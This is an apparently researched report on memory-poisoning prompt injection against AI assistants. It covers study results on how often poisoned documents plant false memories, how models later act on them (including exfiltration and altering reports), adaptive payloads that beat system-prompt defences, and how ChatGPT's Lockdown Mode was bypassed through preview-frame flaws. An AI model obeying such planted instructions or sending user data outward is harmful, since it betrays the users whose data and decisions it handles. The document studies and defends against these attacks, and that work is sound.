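The test set has 700 pairs, each with a document and a goal (the false memory the attacker wants stored). The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court decisions, emails, patents and program code. The simulated user asked an ordinary question about each document.

In 500 pairs, the goal was to change the assistant's behaviour in conversation. The false memory might be that the user prefers a certain brand, distrusts a competitor, holds a political opinion or has a health condition. In the other 200, the goal was an action, such as loosening a security setting, changing figures in a report or sending copies of finished files to an outside address. The researchers used the same reusable payload and changed only the memory it carried, so the results do not depend on tailoring an attack to each document.

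The researchers tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two models from Chinese companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model ran with two memory designs. In one, the model writes memories itself by calling a tool, as ChatGPT did with its "bio" tool. In the other, based on the open-source memory system Mem0, a separate model, the memory manager, reads the exchange afterwards and selects what to keep. The manager receives the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the payload must first make the assistant repeat the false memory in its reply.

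The experiments used simulations of the products. The researchers rebuilt each assistant's system prompt from leaked copies and imitated how the assistant presents uploaded files to its model. The leaked Gemini prompts showed no tool for writing memories, so the researchers supplied a simple one. The Gemini results therefore reflect the behavior of Google's model more than that of its app.

### Most models stored most of the memories

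The table gives the writing rates in percent. The figure after ± is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, which covers chance variation between samples but not differences between the simulation and the real product.

| Model | Behaviour goals, model writes memory | Action goals, model writes memory | Behaviour goals, separate manager | Action goals, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
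| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 ± 0.7 | 97.0 ± 2.5 | 80.4 ± 3.5 | 61.5 ± 6.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 ± 0.3 | 91.5 ± 3.8 | 75.0 ± 3.8 | 46.5 ± 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 ± 4.2 | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 13.6 ± 3.0 | 5.5 ± 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 ± 2.7 | 67.0 ± 6.5 | 54.2 ± 4.4 | 59.0 ± 7.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 ± 1.9 | 81.0 ± 5.5 | 78.8 ± 3.6 | 65.0 ± 6.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 ± 1.7 | 88.5 ± 5.2 | 86.4 ± 3.0 | 82.5 ± 5.0 |

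GPT-5.5 stored all but one in 500 of the behaviour goals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored almost two thirds of the behaviour goals but very few of the action goals. Using a separate manager lowered most of the storage rates, since the attack then had to get past two models.

The size of the reduction depends on the manager. In a smaller test, the researchers paired each assistant with five different managers. Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the false memory in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%. The main experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five, so a stricter manager would probably have produced lower figures in the last two columns.

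The payload matters at least as much as the model. The researchers also tried an older attack that hides the memory in a made-up user review. When GPT-5.5 wrote its own memories, this attack planted only 4.2% of the behaviour goals, against 99.8% for the new payload. A company that had tested GPT-5.5 with the older attack alone could have concluded that the model's memory was fairly safe. Claude's 6.5% on action goals could likewise rise if someone finds a payload that works better on it.

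Claude's resistance seems to come partly from the content of the memories. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 directly to save the action goals, as a user might, it saved 56.5% of them. It apparently rejected many of these memories regardless of where the request came from, and most of the rest when it came from a document. GPT-5.4, by contrast, saved 81% when asked directly and 97% when the request came from a poisoned document. The wording of the goals may have differed between the two tests, so the comparison is rough, but the payload seems to have worked better on GPT-5.4 than a direct request.

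The models also differed in what they told the user when they stored nothing. Claude often said that the document contained an instruction and that it would not follow it, doing so in 42% of these cases for behaviour goals and 61% for action goals. The other models mostly answered the question without mentioning the payload. In one recorded trace, GPT-5.5 recognised a prompt injection in its internal reasoning but gave the user an ordinary reply. Nothing was stored, but the user got no warning about the file and might give it to another assistant.

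### The same model under another company's setup

The researchers also ran models inside reconstructions of other companies' setups. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in the setup modelled on ChatGPT, but less in those modelled on Claude and Gemini. The writing rate therefore depends on both the model and the software around it.

Differences between the setups could explain this. Claude receives an uploaded file inside labelled markers, usually with the file's name, and its system prompt warns that stored memories may be malicious. In the ChatGPT setup, the file's text arrives with no visible wrapper, which makes it harder for the model to tell where the document ends and the user's words begin. Zenity's payload had exploited the same confusion by imitating such markers.

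Claude resisted action goals comparatively well even in the more permissive setups. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that this part of its resistance comes from safety training. If so, OpenAI could reduce how often planted memories take hold by changing how ChatGPT presents files, without waiting for a better model, though markers alone are unlikely to be enough.

### A memory has to fit the conversation

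For the later stages, the researchers put the memories for 400 goals into the store themselves, because Claude had stored too few on its own to test. They then started new conversations without the poisoned document, half on topics related to the planted memory and half on unrelated ones.

When a model selected the relevant memories, it retrieved the planted one in 90–95% of related conversations for behaviour goals and 94–98% for action goals. In unrelated conversations, it retrieved the planted memory 3–8% of the time for behaviour goals and 13–18% for action goals. The paper's method includes rewording the memory to make it easier for a search to find, so an attacker who skips this step might do worse.

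Many memory systems search by similarity instead. They turn each text into a list of numbers and return the stored memories whose numbers are closest to those of the user's request. The researchers tested this with 40 to 60 stored memories. In unrelated conversations, a search that returned the 15 closest memories included the planted behaviour memory 34–44% of the time. Returning only the closest five reduced this to 3–6%. The reduction made almost no difference for planted action memories, which were among the closest five in 98–99% of unrelated tasks.

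Such a search always returns a fixed number of notes, even if nothing in the store is relevant. A request to carry out a task is more similar to a note about how to carry out tasks than to one about the user's hobbies. If the user had many genuine notes about work, the search might return those instead of the planted one, so the 98% figure may be specific to this mixture of memories.

The paper treats ChatGPT as putting every memory into the context, with nothing to filter out the planted one. That matches ChatGPT's older list of saved memories, but OpenAI now describes ChatGPT as searching for relevant context.

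### What the models did with the memory

Once the planted memory was in the context, the use rates in percent were as follows.

| Model | Behaviour, related | Behaviour, unrelated | Action, related | Action, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42 ± 10 | 0 | 83 ± 7.5 | 14 ± 6.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 ± 10 | 0 | 79 ± 8 | 13 ± 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 ± 9 | 2 ± 2.5 | 60 ± 9 | 6 ± 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 ± 7 | 5 ± 4.5 | 89 ± 6.5 | 17 ± 7.5 |
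| Kimi K2.6 | 78 ± 8 | 5 ± 4.5 | 82 ± 7.5 | 12 ± 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85 ± 6.5 | 6 ± 4.5 | 80 ± 7.5 | 11 ± 6 |

Claude had been the least likely to save false memories, but in related conversations it used behaviour memories more often than either GPT model. Its caution about a document did not extend to a note that appeared to come from its own user. The researchers call the underlying failure "contextual assimilation", in which a model mistakes a planted memory for one of the user preferences or circumstances it is supposed to take into account. Models often treated false personal details, such as an invented illness or money problem, as real limits on their advice. Radware had reported the same kind of harm from an altered medical history.

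The behaviour figures count any detectable influence. The memory influenced Claude's answers in 71 of the 200 conversations, and substantially in 45 of those. A language model made these judgements. Its judgements matched those of human raters in 97.5% of the action cases, but less closely on behaviour, where a slight influence is hard to define.

The researchers tested the action goals in a simulated workspace built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. They gave the agent files and tools, and counted the trials in which it carried out or attempted the malicious action. It did so in 27 of 30 server administration trials but only 5 of 54 social media management trials. ChatGPT and Claude have narrower tools and some checks on outgoing requests, so a memory that made an agent try to upload a file in this workspace might not cause a leak from a consumer app.

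The low rates for unrelated conversations are also only limited reassurance, because most of the printed examples each concern one kind of task, such as backing up a shop's website, and would not be expected to affect anything else. The study does not measure how often a standing instruction for every message, like those in SpAIware and ZombieAgent, would work.

### Data theft was hard to plant and easy to trigger

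Memories meant to send data out (exfiltration) were among the hardest to plant. Averaged over several payloads and defences, GPT-5.5 stored 28.8% of the commercial memories, such as a preference for a brand, and 19.7% of the exfiltration memories. Claude stored 11.5% of the commercial memories, but only one exfiltration memory in 675 attempts. These averages include weak payloads and strong defences, so they are useful only for comparing goals. With a separate manager and no defence, GPT-5.5 stored 42.4% of the commercial memories and 7.8% of the exfiltration memories.

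Once such a memory was in the context, the order reversed, and every model carried out exfiltration goals more often than any other category of action goal. The rates ranged from 44.4% for Claude to 66.7% for Gemini, with related and unrelated tasks counted together. A document's instruction to remember an outside address for uploads looks suspicious, but uploading a finished dataset looks routine when the user's own memory already contains a note that such datasets go to an archive for compliance.

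A company that has to choose where to apply strict checks would therefore gain more by applying them when the model saves a memory, because the source document is still in context and can be treated as untrusted.

### Multiplying the stages

Since an attack has to pass all three stages, multiplying their rates gives an estimate of how often the whole chain works. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, action goals and related tasks, the estimate is

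0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.037

or about 4%. The researchers also ran the chain from start to finish with the memories that the documents had actually planted. In related tasks, this gave success rates of 3.0% to 66.0% for action goals, depending on the model. The lowest rate is presumably Claude's, and it is close to the estimate.

At the other end, multiplication gives too high a figure. For GPT-5.4 the product is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.83, or about 79%, but no model's measured rate exceeded 66.0%. Multiplying overall rates is exact only if memories that are easy to plant are neither more nor less likely to work later. The results for the exfiltration goals suggest that this is not always true, since the memories that models most readily acted on were among the hardest to plant. The test of the full chain also used each memory in the words the model had stored, which may have been less effective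 than the standardised versions in the separate tests.

The full chain succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases for behaviour goals in related conversations. In unrelated conversations, it succeeded in at most 1.0% of cases for behaviour goals and 5.0% for action goals.

These rates are for one later conversation, but a planted memory stays until someone removes it. With GPT-5.5, a stored behaviour memory had about a 50% chance of coming back and influencing a related conversation (0.92 × 0.54). If three such conversations were independent, the chance that it would influence at least one would be about 87%. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that ignores a memory once will tend to ignore it again. Someone who rarely talks about the subject may never trigger the memory. How often related conversations occur depends on the user and can't be determined from the study.

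### Twenty-five attacks on the real products

The researchers checked their simulation by uploading some of the documents to the companies' own websites. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude with Sonnet 4.6 each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25.

The 96% figure covers only attacks that had already succeeded in the simulation. It measures how often the real Claude stored a memory that the simulated one had stored, not how often a poisoned file plants a memory in Claude. If these 25 attacks were typical of the successful ones, the real Claude would have stored roughly 60% of the behaviour goals and 6% of the action goals. It might also have stored some that the simulated Claude rejected, but the researchers did not report testing those.

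They report no such test of the Gemini app. They tested the products in spring 2026, before OpenAI extended its new memory system in June and Anthropic changed Claude's memory in August. Nobody has published repeat measurements on the newer systems.

### Warnings in the system prompt

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to save memories when a document asks it to. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this in four forms. The first added a plain warning to the system prompt. The second used a warning they had improved with GEPA, an automated method for refining prompts. The third, called spotlighting, put markers around the document to label it as untrusted and added a strict reminder. The fourth combined the plain warning with spotlighting.

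The researchers tested each defence against the original payload and against an adaptive one developed with the defence in place. An attacker could plausibly develop one the same way, since system prompts leak, as the researchers' own collection of leaked prompts shows. The table gives writing rates in percent for behaviour goals when the model writes its own memories, with the original payload first in each pair and the adaptive one second.

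| Model | No defence | Plain warning | Refined warning | Spotlighting | Plain warning and spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
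| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

A plain warning stopped the attack completely on Gemini but had almost no effect on GPT-5.4. Google's real system prompt may already contain a similar warning, which is another reason not to assume the 88.6% rate applies to the Gemini app.

With the refined warning, the original payload's success rate was at most 6.2% on any model, but the adaptive payload brought it back up to 64.6% on Kimi and 25.2% on DeepSeek. A developer who tested only known attacks would have missed this. The adaptive payload did not always do better, and on DeepSeek with spotlighting it did worse than the original. But an attacker can use whichever payload works, so the higher figure in each pair is the one to plan for.

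By that standard, the refined warning was best for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, while the plain warning with spotlighting was best for GPT-5.5 and Kimi. A company can choose the combination that suits its model, but it would have to repeat the tests for each new model or payload. Action goals followed much the same pattern at lower rates, and Kimi's rate was 37.5% under the refined warning with the adapted payload.

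A defence that stopped a model from saving anything would also score 0%, so the researchers checked whether models with either warning still saved memories when the user asked directly. The models did. The check did not cover requests to save information from a document, such as when a user uploads a booking confirmation and asks the assistant to remember the flight. The study also did not systematically test changes to the software around the model, such as letting users review memories or tracking where each one came from.

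### Detecting the payload

A company could also scan files for injected passages and remove them before the model acts on the files. Pulipaka and colleagues tested language models as scanners. The best one, Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small model from Google, scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating the injected passage.

They also tried probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it processes a document. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen poisoned document higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The best probes that read a single layer of the model reached 0.93 to 0.99, and 125 training documents were enough to exceed 0.95.

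A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable on ordinary uploads, because nearly all uploads are clean. Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned files and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that one file in 10,000 is poisoned. Among 10,000 files, it would flag about 500 clean files and probably the poisoned one. Users would soon demand that the company switch the detector off if it blocked every flagged file, but most would never notice if it only withheld the memory tool for that chat.

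Probes also need access to the model's internals, so only OpenAI could use one on ChatGPT. When the researchers matched two models with a simple method, a probe trained on one did no better than chance on the other. With a more careful method, probes scored 0.74 to 0.85 for nearly all pairs of models. The models therefore seem to react to these payloads in partly similar ways.

The researchers also measured attention, which is how strongly each part of the text influences the model's processing. Payloads that succeeded drew more attention than those that failed. But attention alone isn't always enough for a payload to succeed. In a limited test, one model, GPT-OSS-20B, stored nothing even though the payload drew noticeable attention.

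### MINJA and ideal conditions

Memory attacks had already achieved high success rates before 2026. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), by Shen Dong and colleagues, describes an attack called MINJA. The attacker uses the same agent as the victim and submits ordinary-looking questions until the agent stores misleading records. The agent later draws on those records when it answers the victim. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the attack planted its records in more than 95% of attempts and achieved its aim in more than 70%.

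This requires an agent whose users share one memory. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep personal memories separate for each account, so a stranger can't reach them by chatting with the assistant and needs something like a poisoned file. Dong and colleagues recommend separating users' memories as one remedy.

TechRadar also describes a January 2026 criticism from researchers who studied memory poisoning in agents that handle electronic health records. They noted that MINJA's figures came from idealised conditions and that little was known about how well such attacks work in realistic use.

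*Hidden in Memory* addresses part of this criticism. Its attacker had no access to the agent and could use only a single document, and the researchers confirmed some results on real websites. Half of the memory stores already contained genuine memories, but these made little difference to how often most models saved the planted one. The later conversations were still artificial, however. The researchers wrote half of them to fit the planted memory, and they did not test whether a user would notice the memory and delete it.

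Attacks could also be more successful in real use than a short test suggests. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory, by Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague. Some attacks changed the agent's behaviour gradually or took effect only after a trigger. Checks on individual steps could miss these attacks until their effects appeared in later interactions.

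### Companies that plant their own praise

The best evidence of planted memories outside the laboratory concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were trying to make AI assistants remember them favourably. Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products.

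The prompts were embedded in share links or in buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Some prompts put whole paragraphs of advertising into the assistant's memory. Free tools for building such buttons were available, and their makers promoted them as a way to improve a website's standing with AI systems.

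Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning" and considers it already widespread. It counted attempts, but gives no figure for how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the memory. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and changed over time. Microsoft says it could no longer reproduce several of the behaviours that people had reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot.

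These prompts also reach the model by an easier route than a poisoned file, because a prefilled message arrives as the user's own words rather than in a document the model might distrust. The rates at which planted memories were saved in *Hidden in Memory* therefore don't apply directly to these prompts. But both sources suggest that commercial memories are the most likely to appear in practice. They were among the easiest to plant in the experiments, and many companies have a reason to plant them and little to fear if someone notices.

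There is less evidence that memory poisoning is used for theft. Every case Microsoft found involved a real business rather than a criminal group. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, says that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations come from researchers (O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). In 2025, Google said much the same about prompt injection in general.

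Kasabji's view and Microsoft's are compatible if "attackers" means thieves and not marketers. Neither rules out unnoticed thefts. Microsoft's published search queries look for words such as "remember", "trusted" and "citation" in links, so they are better suited to detecting advertising than theft. They also check only the links in a message, so they would miss a payload inside an attached document.

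## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and its bypass, 2026

The defences in *Hidden in Memory* were meant to stop a model from following instructions in a poisoned file, but an adapted payload could still get past several of them. OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, on the assumption that some payloads will succeed. It turns off features that could send stolen data out, which removes the third of Willison's conditions for theft.

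OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. At first, only organisations on its plans for large companies, schools, healthcare and teachers could use the mode, and an administrator had to assign it to people. OpenAI intended it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most users did not need it. On 4 June, OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. By then, it also suggested using the mode when users would accept fewer features in return for stricter protection.

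OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic. Ordinary software applies them the same way every time, whatever a payload makes the model do. They are what Zenity's speakers called hard boundaries.

The February announcement also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for certain features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The labels inform users but don't block anything. For example, a developer who gives Codex internet access sees the label and an explanation of what changes, what could go wrong and when such access is appropriate. OpenAI says it will remove a label once it decides that better security has reduced the risk enough for general use.

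### What the mode turns off

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists six restrictions. The last column of the table gives one way data could leave through each feature.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on | Possible leak without it |
|---|---|---|
| Live web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, which may be old or missing | Opening addresses in an order that spells out a secret |
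| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web | Loading a picture whose address contains a secret |
| Deep Research | Off | Opening an attacker's address after reading the user's mail |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites for the user | Off | Typing private data into a form |
| Canvas, an editor for text and code | The user can't approve network access for code that ChatGPT wrote there | A program contacting an outside server |
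| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse them | Requesting a file from an address that contains a secret |

The first restriction also closes the small leak that url_safe leaves open, in which ChatGPT spells out a secret by visiting an attacker's indexed pages. If ChatGPT reads a stored copy of a page, the attacker's server receives no request, so the attacker can't tell which page ChatGPT chose. OpenAI states that browsing in Lockdown Mode sends no live requests outside the network it controls.

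In Lockdown Mode, people can still upload and generate images, upload files, use memory and share conversations. The mode does not change whether OpenAI may use a conversation to improve its models, and it does not restrict network access in Codex. OpenAI warns that an injection in an uploaded file or a stored web page could still affect ChatGPT's behaviour or make its answers wrong. A file that altered the user's medical history in ChatGPT's memory, as in Radware's demonstration, could therefore do the same harm with the mode on.

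Because Lockdown Mode leaves memory unchanged, an instruction planted by a poisoned file while the mode is on could still cause harm later. The instruction can't send anything out through the blocked features, but it stays in memory. On the web, the user can turn the mode off for one chat by clicking a label beside the message box. If they later do this for a chat that needs live search, ChatGPT may load the instruction there, with only the ordinary checks to protect the user's data from the attacker.

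The help page does not mention links that the user clicks, so url_safe presumably still handles those. It also does not list the code sandbox, where Check Point Research had found a way to send data out through domain lookups.

### Which connectors still work

Lockdown Mode treats connectors differently depending on the type of account. When it reached personal accounts in June, it allowed connectors that used synced data, which OpenAI had already copied and stored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026). It blocked live access to the other service and write actions, such as creating or changing something there. Searching a synced copy sends no live request for an outsider to observe.

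The current help page is vaguer. It says that on personal and self-serve business accounts, the mode blocks live access and write actions "when those actions conflict with its security protections". It does not explain which actions conflict, and it no longer says that synced connectors keep working on these accounts. Two connected features, Finances (which links ChatGPT to a user's financial accounts) and the shopping agents, are unavailable.

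In workspaces that an organisation manages, administrators decide which apps, and which actions within them, people in Lockdown Mode may use. The mode does not automatically turn off every connector. OpenAI advises against allowing any action in an app the organisation doesn't trust. Even a read action can leak data, because the app's operator receives the search query and a payload could make the model put a secret in it. OpenAI also advises against allowing write actions in a trusted app if outsiders might see the result. For instance, an assistant that can comment on a public web page can publish a stolen key there without loading an image or opening a link.

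OpenAI rates reading from trusted apps as medium risk because those apps can still supply the data an attacker wants. It gives the same rating to write actions that only trusted people can see, though it considers these riskier than reads. An organisation can therefore turn on Lockdown Mode and still leave a way for data to leak by approving the wrong action.

### The Google Drive attack with the mode on

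Zenity's 2025 attack used an uploaded document to make ChatGPT find keys in Google Drive and send them out in an image URL. We can infer from OpenAI's description of Lockdown Mode which step of this attack it would block, but a test would be more reliable.

The user could still upload the document, and its hidden text would reach the model. Lockdown Mode would not make the cover story about a developer with a deadline less likely to work.

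On a personal account, the next step, the Drive search, might fail. If the connector needed live access to Drive, Lockdown Mode should block the search, and the keys would never enter the context. If ChatGPT had a synced copy, the search would have worked under the June rules, but it is unclear from the current help page whether it still would. In a managed workspace, the search would work if the administrator had approved reading from Drive.

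Even if the model found the keys and wrote them into an image address, ChatGPT should not load the image, so Microsoft's storage service would record no request and the attacker would get nothing. The user would still get no proper summary, and the keys might now be in the text of the chat. If so, sharing the chat would expose them, and Lockdown Mode does not restrict sharing.

SpAIware would also fail at the image step. ZombieAgent should fail earlier on a personal account, because its planted memory contained an instruction for ChatGPT to fetch an email from Gmail, which requires live access unless ChatGPT has a synced copy. Even if ChatGPT got the email, it could not visit the attacker's addresses live.

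### A pop-up that escaped the preview

Data could still leave through ChatGPT's web page previews, which the list of restrictions did not cover. When ChatGPT writes a web page for a user, the app can show a preview of it in the chat. The page can contain JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run, and someone other than the user may have influenced what the code does. OpenAI therefore displays the preview in a frame, a page inside another page, and limits what the frame may do. Code in the frame can't read ChatGPT's cookies or stored data, and ChatGPT asks the user before the preview contacts an outside service. Browser developers call such a restricted frame a sandbox, but it is separate from the code sandbox where ChatGPT runs programs.

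Alexey Bukhteyev, a researcher at Check Point, found a way around these limits. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) and Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* explain the fault. The frame had permission to open pop-up windows, and a second permission freed those windows from the frame's restrictions. To prevent misuse, OpenAI had changed the function that opens windows so that ChatGPT caught any direct attempt by the previewed page to use it. But each frame has its own copy of that function, so Bukhteyev placed another frame inside the page and used that frame's unchanged copy. The pop-up opened outside the preview, and the attacker's page inside it could contact any server.

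OpenAI had blocked one way of using a permission but left the permission itself in place. On 18 September 2026, it removed both permissions. Check Point repeated its test and confirmed that the technique no longer worked. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* notes that OpenAI made the change on its own servers, so users did not have to install anything. The details became public on 5 November.

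An attacker could deliver the page through a crafted prompt, a malicious custom GPT or a shared chat. In Clubic's account, the victim talks to the attacker's custom GPT, which sends their messages to the attacker's server. The preview could not read the messages from ChatGPT directly, so the GPT's instructions presumably made the model write them into the page. A poisoned file might also have worked if it could make the model produce such a page, but none of Check Point's scenarios involves a poisoned file.

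The amount of user action the attack required depended on the app. In ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's old desktop program for Windows and macOS, a page could open a window without a click, so chatting with the malicious GPT was enough to cause the leak. Nothing on the screen revealed it. Check Point called the attack "zero-click", a description that applies to this app. OpenAI will close ChatGPT Classic on 30 January 2027 and already offers a replacement.

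The attacker also controlled what the pop-up displayed and could show a fake ChatGPT update under the app's own icon, though the victim still had to click the download to get the malware. If the victim was logged out, the attacker could replace the main window with a fake login page and collect the password. Criminals had already tried something similar without this flaw. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* describes a campaign, reported in May by the security company Push Security, that used real pages on ChatGPT's website to display a fake outage notice and offer a malicious download.

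Eli Smadja of Check Point concluded that AI security controls are only as strong as the application around them, and the case supports him. None of the six restrictions failed. The data left through a window that the app opened on the user's computer, and OpenAI had not considered that window a way for data to leave.

The bypass is consistent with OpenAI's existing warning that Lockdown Mode can't guarantee safety and that connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques may still pose a risk.

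### Parameter Labs and the account takeover

A week before the bypass became public, the security company Parameter Labs published a more powerful attack that also began with the HTML preview. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two attacks used different vulnerabilities in the same component. Check Point's technique opened a new window outside ChatGPT's restrictions, while Parameter's put the attacker's code into ChatGPT's own page, where it could act as the logged-in user.

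Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) describes how the attack worked. The attacker published a chat containing a preview and an interactive graph. To display the graph, ChatGPT loaded MathLive, a math formula library with an on-screen keyboard. The keyboard accepted messages from other windows and frames without properly checking where they came from, and it could insert HTML from those messages into ChatGPT's page. The preview frame could not access that page directly, but it could send the keyboard a message containing the attacker's code.

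Once the code ran, it could list the victim's chats, open ones the victim had never shared, send excerpts to an outside server, and perform actions in the account. The first version required the victim to click on the preview. In a later version, the preview opened by itself, so the victim only had to open the link while logged in.

The attack ran code in the victim's browser, so it did not depend on indirect prompt injection. Lockdown Mode would probably not have helped, because it limits what ChatGPT's features may contact and does not restrict shared conversations. Menow's *ChatGPT : un lien piégé pouvait exposer des conversations privées* points out that checking the link's address would not have helped either, since the link led to the real ChatGPT site.

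Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI reproduced it, raised its severity rating three days later and fixed it on 26 October, two days before Parameter published. The researchers had used only their own accounts and found no sign of attacks on real users. OpenAI paid them $5,000, which Willison thought might be low for such a far-reaching flaw. MathLive changed its keyboard on 31 October to accept messages only from its own site unless a developer allows others.

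TechRadar's headline about the Lockdown Mode bypass mentions access to the victim's "entire chat history", which better describes Parameter's attack. The Hacker News and Clubic report that Check Point's technique could steal messages from a conversation, but neither says it could open the victim's other chats.

### Is the protection worth the lost features?

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, liked Lockdown Mode because it limits the ways data can leave ChatGPT and does not rely on another AI model to recognise an attack. A sufficiently devious payload might fool such a model, but it can't make ChatGPT use a feature that the software has turned off. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not offer robust protection against a determined data thief.

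Evidence for this had appeared only weeks earlier, in May 2026, when The Hacker News (2026) reported that ChatGPT automatically loaded images from web pages it had just summarised. The security company Permiso Security showed that the owner of such an image could learn the user's network address, some details about the browser and the page that the request came from. These details reveal much less than a stolen email would, but they show that outside images still loaded in ordinary chats. Lockdown Mode is meant to prevent such requests.

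The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* calls the mode "a band-aid, not a fix", since the model remains as easy to manipulate as before. This is true, but it matters less for data theft, which also requires a way to send the data out, than for attacks that plant a preference for a company's products or put a false bank account number in a reply. The criticism of OpenAI would be stronger if a fix for the underlying weakness existed, but The Decoder itself says that years of research have not produced one.

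OpenAI has changed how it describes the size of the risk. In December 2025 it said that some attacks on AI browsers were probably here to stay, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder quotes the help page of June 2026 as saying that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", although its impact could grow. OpenAI has since replaced that answer without explaining why. Under the same question, whether prompt injection is a major risk, OpenAI now says only that it is a known risk when an AI system processes untrusted content.

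The claim that most users don't need Lockdown Mode is reasonable if it means that few people have had data stolen this way. Nearly all the known thefts are demonstrations by researchers on their own accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* still calls the risk "not hypothetical", because researchers have repeatedly made the attacks work. A victim might also never notice a leak, so the lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none have happened.

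Ordinary users also have more private data at risk than they did in February. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that Finances became available to free users in the United States on 2 October, and that users could connect their iCloud mail and calendar from 27 October. Finances does not work in Lockdown Mode, so a user who wants advice about a linked bank account has to go without the protection in that chat. OpenAI aims its advice at people with sensitive jobs, but someone with an ordinary job and a connected mailbox, calendar and bank account may have as much reason to worry.

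In *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, The Next Web says that the mode removes most of the usefulness of ChatGPT's agent and research features, but is still worthwhile for people who handle sensitive data. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, also argues that the tradeoff is worthwhile for users at higher risk because of who they are, what they do or what data they work with.

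Someone who only wants a summary of a stranger's PDF loses much less by using Lockdown Mode, because that task needs no live search, outside images, agent or downloads, and uploads work as usual. The mode would not stop the file from planting a memory, but a temporary chat would, because it saves nothing to memory.

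## Which design choices decided each leak

Lockdown Mode blocks routes by which data can leave ChatGPT and keeps most of its other abilities. In many of the cases since 2024, a different choice about memory, connectors or approvals could have stopped the attack before it reached such a route. The last column of the table gives the time from report to fix, or the date of the fix where the interval is unclear.

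| Case | Carrier | Secret reached | Exit channel | Memory involved? | Rule that failed | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpAIware, 2024 | Web page or document | Messages and replies in later chats | Image address | Yes, a planted instruction | OpenAI's address check ran only if the app requested it | About three months for the exit; memory writing stayed open |
| Gemini's delayed trigger, 2025 | Uploaded document | None; the attack changed stored facts | None | Yes, planted false facts | Gemini withheld sensitive tools for one turn only | No announced fix |
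| Tenable's attacks on ChatGPT, 2024–2025 | Blog comment or web page | Memories and chat history | Images and links behind Bing addresses | Yes, in one version | A browsing model without private data could still instruct ChatGPT | OpenAI had fixed some flaws after ten months |
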